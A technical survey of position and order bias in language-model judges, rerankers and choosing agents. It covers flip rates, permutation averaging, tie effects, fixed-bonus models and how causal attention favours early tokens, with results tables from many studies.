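A change in scores does not always change a decision. In best-of-N selection, a system generates several answers to the same prompt, a judge scores each one and the system keeps the best. The judge uses the same rubric for every answer, so if listing the rubric's scores in a different order raised every answer's score by one point, the winner would be the same. Order matters here only if it affects some answers more than others. For example, a judge that gives one answer either a 4 or a 5 may give it a 5 when 5 is listed last, while a rival answer gets a 4 in any order.

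Xu and colleagues tested this with four candidate answers per prompt. They ranked the candidates by average score over the ten balanced orders, then over ten runs with the rubric in its usual order. The two rankings had different top candidates on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and the dataset. Even for GPT-OSS-120B, which had almost no overall preference for any position, the top candidate differed on 21% to 38% of prompts. Xu and colleagues explain that the ranking depends on how much individual scores vary, not on the judge's average preference.

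Ties may also account for many of these changes. At temperature zero, ten readings of the same prompt usually give the same whole number, so two of the four candidates may easily share the top score. Suppose the usual order gives scores of 4, 4, 3 and 3, and the balanced orders give averages of 4.1, 4.3, 3.2 and 3.0. If the software breaks ties by choosing the candidate it processed first, the winner changes from the first candidate to the second, even though the usual order gave them equal scores. The paper does not describe how ties were handled. The 15% to 41% is therefore best read as how often averaging over many orders would change the choice, and may overstate how often a new order reverses a real preference.

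The same scores can serve as rewards in training. The model writes answers, a judge scores them against a rubric, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers normally write a rubric once and reuse it, so its order could give the same kinds of answer an undeserved advantage every time, and the model could learn to produce more of them. If the order varied at random, its effect on the scores would mostly add noise, which slows learning. Xu and colleagues warn that a reward model trained on rubric scores would be given a different winner on about a quarter of prompts. They did not train a model to measure how much this would change its behaviour.

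Pairwise judges pose a similar risk when they label preferences for training or compare a new model with an old one. If the new model's answer always comes first, a judge's bias towards the first answer looks like an improvement in the model. The order of the data can also distort tests of the judges. Norman and colleagues found that a standard way of loading RewardBench puts the response people preferred first in every pair. A judge that always chose the first response would then get a perfect score, so they shuffled each pair before testing.

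## Ranking long lists and picking one item from them

When a language model reranks search results, it normally receives them in the order produced by a faster search system. This order is informative, unlike the order of the options in a multiple-choice question, because the faster system sorts the documents by estimated relevance.

### Reranking with a moving window

*Is ChatGPT Good at Search?* (2023) describes the moving-window method that many later listwise rerankers follow. GPT-3.5 could not read 100 passages at once, so the software showed it 20 at a time, starting from the bottom of the list:

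1. The model ranks passages 81 to 100, and the software puts them in their new order.
2. The window moves up ten places. The model now ranks places 71 to 90, which hold the ten best passages from the first window and ten new ones.
3. The window keeps moving up until the model has ranked places 1 to 20, which takes nine calls in all.

A ranker that made no mistakes would put the ten best passages in the top ten places regardless of the incoming order, because the best ten so far always move on to the next window. Real models make mistakes, and the incoming order determines how many chances they have to misplace a given passage. A passage that starts in the top ten appears only in the last window, while one that starts in the bottom ten must finish in the top half of eight windows in a row to reach that window. If it has a 90% chance each time, it will get there 43% of the time.

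Rankings are usually scored with nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 100 and gives credit for relevant passages in the top ten, with more for those placed higher. On 43 queries, GPT-3.5 scored 65.8 when it received the passages in the order produced by BM25, a standard keyword search. It scored 32.8 when that order was reversed and 25.2 when it was random. BM25 scored 50.6 without reranking, so GPT-3.5's ranking of the shuffled passages was much worse than BM25's original list.

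The software can also preserve the incoming order. Language models sometimes leave passages out of their reply, and Qiao, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* that a common remedy is to add them at the end in their original order.

Models trained specifically for reranking depend much less on a good starting order. Qiao and colleagues tested several on the same benchmark, with a different fast system. Shuffling the passages lowered the score of the reranker First from 68.2 to 67.3 and barely changed RankZephyr's (from 69.3 to 69.6). On ten other datasets, First lost an average of 1.8 points and RankZephyr lost 1.3. The 40-point drop of 2023 is not typical of these specialised models.

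Qiao and colleagues did find a bias in a more controlled test, in which they moved the relevant passage through all 20 places in the prompt. The existing rerankers did worse when it came late. One likely cause is their training data, in which relevant passages tend to come early. Qiao and colleagues trained a new reranker on lists that put each passage in many different places, and gave more weight in training to rare movements, such as from the bottom of the list to the top. The new reranker's scores hardly depended on where the relevant passage was. It did worse than RankZephyr when that passage was in one of the first three places, as expected without a bias towards early passages, but it still had the best average score on the ten datasets with the passages in their original order.

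### Copying, overlooking and preferring

A reranker's output can depend on the incoming order for different reasons. The model may mostly keep the order it receives, which looks like skill if the fast system that produced that order ranked the items well. It may overlook items in some positions, often in the middle of a long prompt, and so rank a good passage there too low. Or it may process every item but still favour a certain position, so that a mediocre passage ranks higher when moved there.

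These behaviours need different tests. Reversing the list detects copying, because a model that copies the input order will reverse its output too. Moving a single good item through the list shows where the model overlooks it. To detect a preference for a position, researchers can shuffle many lists and count how often the model ranks the item in each position first.

In *Found in the Middle*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report scores that suggest GPT-4 copied the order it was given. They gave it the top 20 passages from a strong, fast system in a single prompt, without a moving window. The fast system's order scored 73.1 and 72.0 on two sets of queries, and GPT-4's typical rankings scored 73.2 and 72.0, though similar scores do not prove that the orders were the same. Combining GPT-4's rankings from 20 shuffled prompts raised the scores to 76.9 and 78.5, so GPT-4 could have improved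 on the list.

The best-known evidence that models overlook items comes from Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle*. They gave models a question and 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that passage's position. Accuracy was generally highest when the passage came first or last and lowest when it was in the middle. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 56.1% of the questions correctly with no passages and 88.3% when it received only the right one. With 20 or 30 passages and the right one in the worst position, it scored lower than it did with no passages.

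Liu and colleagues put the irrelevant passages in random order and told the models so, but the pattern stayed the same, so copying or trusting the incoming order does not explain this result well. They also asked models to find a random string in a list of up to 300 pairs of strings. The long-context version of GPT-3.5 Turbo scored only 45.6% in the worst case, but reached 100% when the prompt stated the request before the list as well as after it. The same change hardly helped with the Wikipedia questions.

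The curve varies with the model and the length of the prompt. *HELMET* (2024) repeated the test with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens and found that models generally did best with information near the end. Some still favoured the beginning, but in long prompts they often did better with information in the middle than at the start.

Using a document is also different from choosing one. In the test by Liu and colleagues, only one passage contained the answer, and the models didn't have to identify it. A model could fail because it missed that passage or because another one misled it, and it could succeed from memory without using the passages. A ranking task may include several good candidates, and "Lost in the Middle" doesn't show which of them a model will put first.

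### Even exposure and unstable rankings

Recommender systems often use language models as rerankers too. In August 2026, Bito, Ren and He (2026), in *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, tested three open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters on lists of films and books. They showed each list in 20 random orders and read the ranking directly from the model's probabilities, so none of the variation came from random sampling. Their measures start from q(i, j), the share of the 20 rankings that put item i above item j:

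- Pairwise instability shows how far q changes with the places of the two items. Bito and colleagues divide the prompt into regions such as head, middle and tail, compute q for each combination of regions, and subtract the lowest value from the highest.
- Global inconsistency is the share of pairwise preferences that contradict the single ranking that fits all 20 rankings best.
- Output consistency is the average Kendall's τ between two of the rankings. τ equals 1 − 2d, where d is the share of pairs that the two rankings put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for random ones.

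They compared the plain model with three corrections. Bootstrapping combines the rankings from three shuffled prompts. SGS asks for the best item, removes it, shuffles the rest and repeats until the list is empty. STELLA first estimates how the model's choices depend on place, then uses the estimate to correct its choices over several shuffled prompts. These are the results for Llama 3.2 3B on lists of 25 films:

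| Method | Lists with a relevant film in the top five | Pairwise instability | Global inconsistency | Output consistency (τ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 55.6% | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.64 |
| Bootstrapping | 54.8% | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| SGS | 56.3% | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.83 |
| STELLA | 59.2% | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.12 |

Bito and colleagues also measured exposure, or how often items in each prompt position reach the top five. With the plain model, early items reached the top five less often than late ones, the opposite of the bias Qiao and colleagues found in their specialised rerankers. STELLA made exposure much more even and found the most relevant films, but its rankings were by far the least stable. Two of its rankings of the same films differed on 44% of pairs, compared with 18% for the plain model.

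This is possible because exposure is an average over many lists. A ranker that put the films in random order would give every place the same exposure, yet two of its rankings would disagree on half of the pairs. Correcting the average advantage of a place therefore does not stop a particular film from winning in one order and losing in another. Similarly, a pairwise judge with no net position bias can still have a high flip rate.

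The three measures of consistency always put the four methods in the same order, but they are less independent than their names suggest. With only 20 orders and three regions, each of the nine combinations of regions occurs about twice per pair of films. A ranker that chose at random would therefore score around 0.9 for pairwise instability, even though position had no effect on its choices. Global inconsistency also rises whenever rankings disagree, even if the majority preferences fit a single order. τ gives a swap between the last two films the same weight as a swap between the first two, so some of STELLA's instability may be too far down the list for a user to see. SGS was the most stable method, but it needs 25 sequential model calls to rank a list of 25.

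A strong model can have very little position bias when the list is short. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, used GPT-5.2 to rank five responses to each of 3,000 questions, five times per question and in a random order each time. Depending on its place in the list, a response was ranked first between 17.9% and 22.4% of the time, close to the 20% expected without bias. The difference is small, though with 15,000 rankings it is too large to be chance. The average τ between rankings of the same responses was 0.78, so two rankings disagreed on about 11% of pairs. Some of this disagreement may be random variation rather than an effect of order, since Sana and colleagues did not deliberately repeat any order to tell the two apart.

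### Circular preferences

A judge's preferences are circular if it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. No ranking can agree with all three verdicts. Position bias alone can produce circular preferences. A judge that always picks the first answer will have them if one prompt shows A before B, another shows B before C and a third shows C before A.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared the answers of three models at a time to look for circular preferences, where a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. They ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results. GPT-4 Turbo's preferences were circular on 4.0% of questions when the three models clearly differed in quality and on 8.4% when they were similar. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate was between 21% and 23% in every case. The more the order affected GPT-4 Turbo's preferences on a question,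 the more likely they were to be circular. Using both orders gave GPT-4 Turbo 17% to 44% fewer order-related circles than using a single random order for each comparison.

Xu and colleagues conclude that position bias is a major cause of circular preferences but not the only one, because GPT-4 Turbo was sometimes circular even on questions where swapping the answers changed none of its verdicts. Such cases seem to have been very rare, as their counts imply about two among the 180 circles in the four groups of models they tested. Better evidence for a second cause is that asking the judge to reason before its verdict reduced position bias but produced more circles. Answers of similar quality could also explain the correlation between position bias and circular preferences, by making a judge both more sensitive to order and more likely to contradict itself.

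The effect on leaderboards is milder than these rates suggest. GPT-4 Turbo's preferences among 20 models were not circular when Xu and colleagues averaged them over all the questions. But only a fifth of the models kept the same rank regardless of which model served as the common opponent.

### Combining rankings from several orders

Permutation self-consistency, the method that Tang and colleagues used to improve GPT-4's rankings, treats the rankings from different orders as votes:

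1. Shuffle the list and ask the model to rank it.
2. Repeat this with new shuffles, 20 times in their experiments.
3. For any possible final ranking, count the pairs on which it disagrees with each of the model's rankings, and add up the counts.
4. Return the ranking with the smallest total.

Their example is the query "what are shrews?" with three passages. One says that cats hunt shrews, one describes shrews as mole-like mammals, and one says that shrews use their noses to find prey. The right order is mammals, noses, cats. Suppose that the model makes a different mistake in each of the first two orders and none in the third:

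| Order in the prompt | Model's ranking | Disagreements with "mammals, noses, cats" |
|---|---|---|
| cats, mammals, noses | noses, cats, mammals | 2 |
| noses, mammals, cats | mammals, cats, noses | 1 |
| mammals, cats, noses | mammals, noses, cats | 0 |

The right order has 3 disagreements in total. The other five rankings have between 4 and 6, so the method returns the right one. Here a majority vote on each pair would give the same result, but in longer lists the majorities can be circular, and the method still returns the ranking that contradicts the fewest votes. Finding that ranking exactly is hard for long lists, although fast approximate methods exist.

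Tang and colleagues prove that the result approaches the true ranking as the number of shuffles grows, provided the model always gets at least some pairs right and ranks the rest at random. This assumption rules out mistakes that do not depend on order. For example, a model that always ranks a long passage above a better short one will repeat the mistake in every shuffle.

The method helped most when the model was weak or the task was hard. When the models sorted lists of ten sums by size, the correlation with the correct order rose from 0.64 to 0.75 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.84 to 0.90 for GPT-4. When GPT-4 reranked 100 BM25 passages with a moving window, the score rose only from 75.0 to 75.7. The method lowered the score of RankVicuna, a reranker already trained to be less sensitive to order, by about half a point when it started from the stronger fast system's list. Five shuffles gave about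 two thirds of the improvement from the 20 used in the main experiments, with a quarter of the computation.

### Encoding the candidates separately

Another approach changes how the model processes the list. A language model normally gives each token a position code that depends on its place in the prompt. *Self-Calibrated Listwise Reranking with Large Language Models* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that gives every candidate the same set of position codes and processes each candidate independently. An added layer turns the model's internal state at the end of each candidate into a relevance score. This score depends only on the query and the candidate, so reordering the list cannot change it.

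The disadvantage is that the model no longer compares the candidates with one another, which was the main reason for putting them in one prompt. Ren and colleagues therefore compute a second score for each candidate. They add the candidates' identifiers at the end of the prompt, where the model can draw on the whole list, but prevent the identifiers from influencing one another. The independent scores guide the second scores during training, and only the second scores determine the final ranking.

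This makes scores from different prompts easier to compare and avoids the overlapping windows, but order may still affect the ranking. The software splits a long list into groups, and a candidate's second score can depend on the others in its group. If a different input order changes the groups, the ranking may change too.

### Choosing a job candidate

Search benchmarks include human judgements of which passages are relevant, but many real choices have no answer key. Researchers can't measure a model's accuracy on those choices, but they can randomise the order of the options and see how much it affects the choice. *Is ChatGPT Good at Search?* advised against using language models to rank job candidates or products because of the risk of racial, gender and other biases, though the order in which candidates are listed can affect the choice more than their gender does.

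Rozado's 2025 study tested 22 models on 70 professions for both kinds of bias. According to *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), nearly all of them preferred women. *Fragile preferences* compares the sizes of the two effects in three older models. GPT-4o-mini chose the woman 54.8% of the time. The paper first used pairs of candidates of the same gender to find which place each model favoured, then measured how often the model chose the candidate in that place:

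| Model | Same-gender pairs | Mixed-gender pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 93.6% | 92.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 87.6% | 84.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 89.2% | 72.3% |

If each pair appeared equally often in both orders, GPT-4o-mini's 92.8% means that swapping the candidates would change its choice in at least 86% of the mixed-gender pairs. An employer who always listed applicants alphabetically would give some of them a large advantage for no good reason. In an audit for gender bias that always listed the man first, a preference for the first place would look like a preference for men. Gender had a larger influence on Llama 3 8B, whose preference for its favoured place was 17 points weaker in mixed-gender pairs.

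### Choosing a product on a page

Shopping agents are programs that choose and buy products for a user. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop that showed eight products in two rows of four. They randomised the places of the products and varied their prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and promotional labels. From thousands of choices, they estimated a score U for each product, with separate contributions from its row, its column and its other features. The model's probability of choosing product j is

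P(j) = exp(Uⱼ) / Σₖ exp(Uₖ)

Their estimates imply the following choice rates for eight identical products. Without an effect of place, every rate would be 12.5%.

| Model | Top left | Most favoured place | Least favoured place |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37% | 37% (top left) | 4% (bottom row, third column) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11% | 27% (top row, second column) | 3% (bottom left) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13% | 20% (top row, third column) | 6% (bottom row, second column) |

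All three models preferred the top row but favoured different columns, so a shop cannot assume that the top left corner is best for every agent. Moving a product from the bottom right corner to one of the two middle places in the top row made Claude Sonnet 4 about five times as likely to choose it. For both Claude and GPT-4.1, moving a product up a row increased its chance of being chosen roughly as much as halving its price.

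When Allouah and colleagues replaced the page with a plain text list of products, Claude and GPT-4.1 favoured the first position and Gemini the third, so the page layout was not the only cause of the bias. Telling the models to ignore position did little to reduce it. These preferences can change quickly. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash shifted its preference from the bottom row to the top, so the figures for these 2025 models may not apply to current agents.

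### Choosing an offer as it arrives

An agent choosing from a shop page has all the products in front of it, but in a negotiation offers arrive one after another, and the agent may be able to accept one before it has seen the rest. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, studied this in a simulated market from Microsoft, where customers' agents search for businesses, exchange messages with the businesses' agents and pay for orders. Every model they tested strongly favoured the first proposal it received. They estimate that responding quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering better quality.

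A business that responds quickly can benefit in two ways. The customer's agent may accept its offer before any others arrive, or the agent may wait for several offers and then prefer the one at the top of its message history. Only the second is a position bias in the usual sense. Shuffling the offers in the prompt could reduce that bias, but it would not help an agent that accepts an offer too early. That agent would first need a rule for how long to wait or how many offers to collect.

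## Why close calls are the ones that flip

The order of the answers can strongly affect a judge's verdicts on some pairs and barely affect them on others. In the 2023 tests, GPT-4 changed its verdicts far more often when comparing Vicuna with ChatGPT than when comparing Vicuna with the clearly weaker Alpaca. A likely reason is that a small advantage for one position can decide a close comparison but can't outweigh a large difference in quality.

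### A fixed bonus for first place

Suppose a judge compares responses X and Y, with X first. Let q be how much better X seems to the judge than Y, and let b be a fixed bonus for whichever response is in first place. A judge that favours second place has a negative b. The judge picks X if

q + b > 0

After the swap, Y comes first and gets the bonus. Its advantage over X is −q, so the judge picks Y if

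−q + b > 0

Let b be 1. If q is 3, X wins by 4 when it comes first and by 2 when it comes second. If q is 0.4, X wins by 1.4 when it comes first, but Y wins by 0.6 when Y does. In general, the position decides the winner if q lies between −b and b, and the same response wins both times if q lies outside that range. Leaving aside exact ties, the verdict flips exactly when

|q| < |b|

The flip rate therefore depends on how many pairs are close. If q follows a normal distribution around zero with standard deviation s, then

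flip rate = 2Φ(|b|/s) − 1

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. The spread s shows how far apart the responses typically seem to the judge. If b is half of s, the flip rate is 38%. If s doubles and b stays the same, the flip rate falls to 20%.

A new judge may therefore flip half as often as an old one only because it separates the responses better. On pairs that still look equally good to the new judge, order matters as much as before. The net position bias cannot be used to distinguish this from a drop in b, because it falls too, from 0.19 to 0.10. Every flip in this model favours the same place, so the net bias is always half the flip rate. Measuring b itself requires a margin, such as log-odds, from both orders. The two margins are q + b and −q + b, so their average is b.

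Denney and DiGiuseppe's results for JEV are consistent with this. Swapping the order of the answers almost never changed verdicts that JEV gave with fairly high confidence, though its probabilities still slightly favoured the answer shown second.

### Uncertainty between the leading options

In *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023) proposed that order matters when a model is unsure which of its top two or three options is right. They tested GPT-4 and InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, on five sets of questions, and used the answer key to look for the option orders that gave the highest and lowest accuracy. The difference between the two ranged from 13 points for GPT-4 on a set of logic puzzles to 74 points for InstructGPT on the same puzzles.

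Some of Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's evidence for uncertainty is weak. For over 94% of the order-sensitive questions, the models agreed that more than one option could be a highly probable answer, but the paper gives no figure for the other questions to compare this with. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also found that order had a larger effect where the models made more mistakes. This is partly arithmetic, because a question that a model gets right in only some orders adds to both the number of mistakes and the measured effect of order.

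In a more convincing test, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka asked each model to sort the options by probability, then fixed the top two in adjacent places and reordered the others. On questions with four or five options, the difference between the highest and lowest accuracy across orderings shrank to between 10% and 38% of its original size. Most of the effect therefore came from the positions of the two leading options.

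Huang, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Consider, Then Choose*, found a way to measure uncertainty that order cannot affect. Qwen3-8B scored each of 20 categories on its own, by the log-odds of "yes" against "no", and the researchers converted the scores into probabilities. They then showed the model the whole list in two orders and checked whether its answer changed:

| Probability of the leading category, scored alone | Answers changed by a shuffle |
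|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | More than a third |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 30% |
| 0.9 to 0.999 | About 17% |
| 0.999 or more | 7% |

This was hard to predict from the model's answers to the full list, whose average probability was 93% in the least certain group and 99.5% in the most certain. Longer lists also produced more close calls. As the number of categories rose from two to 20, the share of questions with a leading probability below 90% rose from 7% to 24%, and the flip rate rose from about 5% to between 17% and 19%.

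The bottom row of the table is hard to explain with a fixed bonus. At a probability of 0.999, the leading category leads every other category by at least 6.9 in log-odds. A bonus large enough to overcome that lead would also decide nearly every closer question. Either the effect of position varies widely between questions, or the separate scores poorly predict how the model compares categories in a list.

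Huang and colleagues also report that in over 90% of flips, at least one of the two answers was among the model's top three categories. This is a lenient test, since the model's first answer will usually be in the top three anyway. Both answers were in the top three in 43% to 80% of flips, depending on the model and the dataset, so order sometimes favours a category that looked unlikely on its own.

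### Removing the evidence for an answer

Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino (2025) tested the role of uncertainty in another way in *Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering*, by making the same questions harder. They used 7,609 Italian questions, each with a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. In the first version, the models saw each question with a passage that contained the correct answer. The second version left out the passage. In the third, both answers were irrelevant, and the researchers arbitrarily treated one as correct.

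They added two English datasets that call for more subjective judgement. WebGPT contains pairs of answers that people rated for quality. Winning Arguments contains pairs of similar replies from an online debate forum. In each pair, only one reply changed the original poster's mind. The table gives each model's accuracy with the better answer first minus its accuracy with that answer second, in percentage points. A positive number means the model favoured the answer shown first.

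| Model | With passage | Without passage | Irrelevant answers | WebGPT | Winning Arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +9.4 | +37.4 | +54.0 | +46.5 | −34.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | +1.1 | +3.3 | −17.9 | +17.3 | −52.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 | +2.1 | +15.3 | +35.4 | +30.1 | −48.7 |
| Gemini 2 | +1.7 | −6.9 | −26.6 | −4.7 | −29.6 |
| Phi-4 14B | +1.1 | −12.4 | +41.7 | +28.3 | −64.2 |

In the first three columns, the size of the effect grows for every model as the evidence disappears, as the fixed-bonus model predicts. Labruna and colleagues call the growth exponential, but three levels of uncertainty with no numerical scale can't establish the shape of a curve.

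A fixed bonus can matter more often when there is less separation between the answers, but it can't turn a preference for first place into a preference for second. Yet Phi-4's preference switched direction twice within the Italian questions alone, and all five models favoured the second reply in Winning Arguments, although four of them favoured the first answer in WebGPT. So b must at least depend on the task.

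### Quality gaps and harder benchmarks

Shi and colleagues found that all their judges were more consistent when the two candidates differed more in quality. Some of this relationship is built into the measure, because they measured quality by the judge's own verdicts and counted each inconsistent verdict as half a win for each side. If c and d are the shares of pairs that the two candidates win in both orders, then the quality gap, which is the distance of a candidate's win rate from one half, equals |c − d|/2. Consistency is at least c + d, so it is always at least twice the gap. For example, a gap of 0.4 guarantees a consistency of at least 80%, whatever caused the flips.

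Norman and colleagues' results avoid this circularity because JudgeBench has objectively correct answers. The median flip rate was 0.09 on MT-Bench and 0.17 on the harder JudgeBench. To produce that increase in the fixed-bonus model, b/s would have to rise from about 0.11 to 0.21, which would happen if the responses seemed half as far apart to the judges. These b/s values are rough because the judges could also call ties on MT-Bench.

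The flip rate rose for 13 of the 17 judges and fell for four, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro:

| Judge | Correct on JudgeBench | Flips on MT-Bench | Flips on JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.4% | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.6% | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.0% | 4.1% | 8.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.1% | 7.8% | 18.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 7.7% | 25.3% |

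These exceptions make sense if flipping depends on how far apart the responses seem to a particular judge. A judge that can find the error in a JudgeBench answer has a clear reason to reject it. On MT-Bench, the same judge may have to choose between two good answers that differ mainly in style. A judge that can't find the error sees two plausible answers on JudgeBench, so the pair is a close call. Across the 17 judges, the rank correlation between accuracy and flip rate on JudgeBench is −0.89. Some of this correlation is arithmetic, because a judge that picks a different answer after the swap must be wrong once. But Llama 3.3 70B's flips alone would still allow an accuracy of up to 87%, far above the 66% it achieved.

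A steady verdict can still be wrong, since q is only the advantage the judge perceives. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) tested four small open judges on JudgeBench. On pairs whose verdict did not flip, the judges were right only 60% to 69% of the time.

### When flips go both ways

If a judge gives one position a fixed bonus, all of its flips favour that position. *BayesJudge* (2026), which presents a method for evaluating human and model judges, reports the direction of flips for three judges on SummEval. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the text shown second in both orders 794 times, and the text shown first only once. The counts were 273 and 27 for GPT-4o-mini, and 68 and 38 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A fixed bonus therefore describes Claude Haiku 4.5 very well and DeepSeek-V4-Flash poorly.

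It also fails for GPT-4 in the MT-Bench results of Shi and colleagues. GPT-4 changed 18% of its verdicts when the answers were swapped, but its preference score was only +0.02, so it favoured the second position in about 10% of pairs and the first in about 8%. Random variation can produce flips in both directions, but GPT-4's repetition stability of 0.97 implies that two runs of the same prompt would differ only about 6% of the time.

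Random variation is a serious alternative explanation for flips on close pairs. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that repeating the prompt in the same order also changed verdicts most often on near-ties, but it did not test swapping the answers on those pairs. Shaik and colleagues ran both tests on 100 JudgeBench pairs. Repeating the prompt changed no verdicts for any of the four judges, while swapping the answers changed between 19 and 47 verdicts per judge.

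Their study also provides a sharper test of the fixed bonus. If b is positive and the same for every pair, a verdict flips exactly when the margin in the original order, q + b, is between 0 and 2b, so one run would be enough to identify every flip. Shaik and colleagues tried to predict flips from the margin, measured as the difference between the logits of the two verdicts. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen pair that flips gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen pair that doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The logit margin alone scored between 0.52 and 0.74. Adding the judge's choice, its stated confidence and the lengths of the answers raised the best result only to 0.78.

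This suggests that the effect of position varies from pair to pair. However, the judges wrote brief reasoning before their verdicts, which may have settled the choice and made the final logits uninformative. A predictor that used the judges' internal states just before the verdict did better, scoring 0.62 to 0.85, so those states contain some information about which pairs will flip that the margin lacks.

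### A bonus or a different reading

The additive model assumes that q depends only on the pair of responses, not on their order. But order might change how the judge interprets the responses. The judge may read the second response as a rebuttal of the first, and may use the first as the standard for the second. Labruna and colleagues suggest something similar for Winning Arguments, since stronger arguments in online debates often follow weaker ones, but they did not test this explanation.

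Direct measurements of b give mixed support to the additive model. In *The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026), three judges compared 500 answers with reference answers in both orders, on a scale from +2 for a strong win by the first answer to −2 for a strong win by the second. The average of the two verdicts gives b, which was +0.89 for Nemotron 3 Nano and −0.33 for both DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-9B. The judges also compared 4,000 answers with exact copies of themselves, where q must be zero. Nemotron's average verdict was +0.92, close to the first estimate, but DeepSeek called a tie 95.8% of the time and Qwen 99.6%.

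The copies confirm a simple bonus only for Nemotron, although Gondara and colleagues regard them as confirmation of the bias. The other two judges may have a bonus too small to turn an exact tie into a win, or they may detect identical texts and treat them as a special case. Their bias might also arise only when the answers differ.

*Utility Engineering* (2025), a study of preferences in language models, proposes that order effects are a learned way to express indifference. A model forced to choose between two outcomes it values equally may always answer "A", which becomes an even split once researchers average over both orders. *Utility Engineering* supports this by showing that descriptions of the models' preferences fit better with that averaging than without it. But averaging would also cancel an ordinary bonus for one position, so the better fit doesn't show that the models learned to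 express indifference.

Changing the quality of all the options together is a better test of the fixed bonus. If both options improve equally, q stays the same, so a fixed bonus should have the same effect. *Fragile preferences* found instead that models favoured the first option when the options were good and later ones when they were poor. This rules out a single bonus for all pairs, though the bonus could still depend on overall quality.

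Measuring the margin several times in each order, before the judge writes any reasoning, would show how much b varies. If the average of the two orders is the same for every pair, a fixed bonus is enough to explain the position effect. If the average differs between pairs but is stable when the prompts are repeated, the effect depends on content.

Researchers could test whether the judge treats the second response as a reply to the first by telling it that the two came from separate discussions, or by putting unrelated text between them. Changing the description should weaken a bias that comes from reading the responses as a debate, but not a bias toward the position itself. Researchers could also check whether the judge's criticisms of the same response change with the order. If they do, position has probably affected more than the final choice, although the judge may also produce reasons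 to fit a choice that position had already determined.

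## How causal attention and position encoding favour some places

The causal mask in a language model lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. When the model compares two responses, it can therefore use the first while processing the second, but not the reverse. Swapping the responses changes which one is processed with access to the other. Position encoding also makes order matter, because it gives the model information about where tokens stand in the text. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* that nothing else in a standard model can produce an order effect, because every other operation in a layer handles each token separately.

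### Attention and the mask

In an attention layer, the model computes three lists of numbers for each token, called its query, key and value. It multiplies the query of token i by the key of token j to score how relevant j is to i, and softmax turns the scores into weights:

weight of j for i = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σᵣ exp(qᵢ·kᵣ/√d)

Here d is the number of entries in each key. The output for token i is the average of the values, using these weights. The causal mask restricts j and r to positions up to i. A model learns by predicting each next token, and without the mask it could copy that token from later in the text.

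Attention computes a weighted average, which does not depend on the order of its terms. Without a mask or position encoding, a model could not distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". Any method that removes the order of the options therefore has to preserve the order of the words within each option.

In a judge's prompt, the model's internal states for the first response do not depend on the second, while its states for the second can reflect whether it repeats or contradicts the first. *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning* (McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues, 2024) describes the same advantage for later options in multiple choice. The tokens at the end of the prompt can draw on both responses, as can any reasoning the judge writes. The judge can therefore compare the two in both directions, but it has richer information about the second.

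### Three tokens with uniform attention

The mask also affects how much each token contributes to the final result. Suppose a prompt has three tokens, and each spreads its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it. After one layer, the last token's state is an equal mix of all three tokens.

In the second layer, the last token again averages three states, but these are now mixtures. The first state contains only token 1, the second is half token 1 and half token 2, and the third contains a third of each. Token 1's share of the result is

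(1 + 1/2 + 1/3)/3 = 11/18

Token 2 gets 5/18 and token 3 gets 2/18. After a third layer, the shares are about 0.79 for token 1, 0.18 for token 2 and 0.04 for token 3. No layer gives token 1 extra weight, but its share grows because it is part of every later token's state.

Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, derives the general formula. If x is a token's position in a long prompt, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, its influence on the last token after H layers of uniform attention is proportional to

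(ln(1/x))^(H−1) / (H−1)!

After one layer, the formula gives every position the same influence. For a prompt that consists only of two equally long responses, it gives the first response 50% of the influence after one layer, 85% after two and 97% after three.

### Convergence on the first token

Real attention is not uniform, but Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, prove that the first token wins in the end even if the weights depend on content. As the number of layers grows, its share of the influence on every token approaches 1. The share of any later token j shrinks at least as fast as

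C(1 − (j − 1)ε)^t

where t is the depth, C is a constant and ε is a lower limit on every attention weight that the mask allows.

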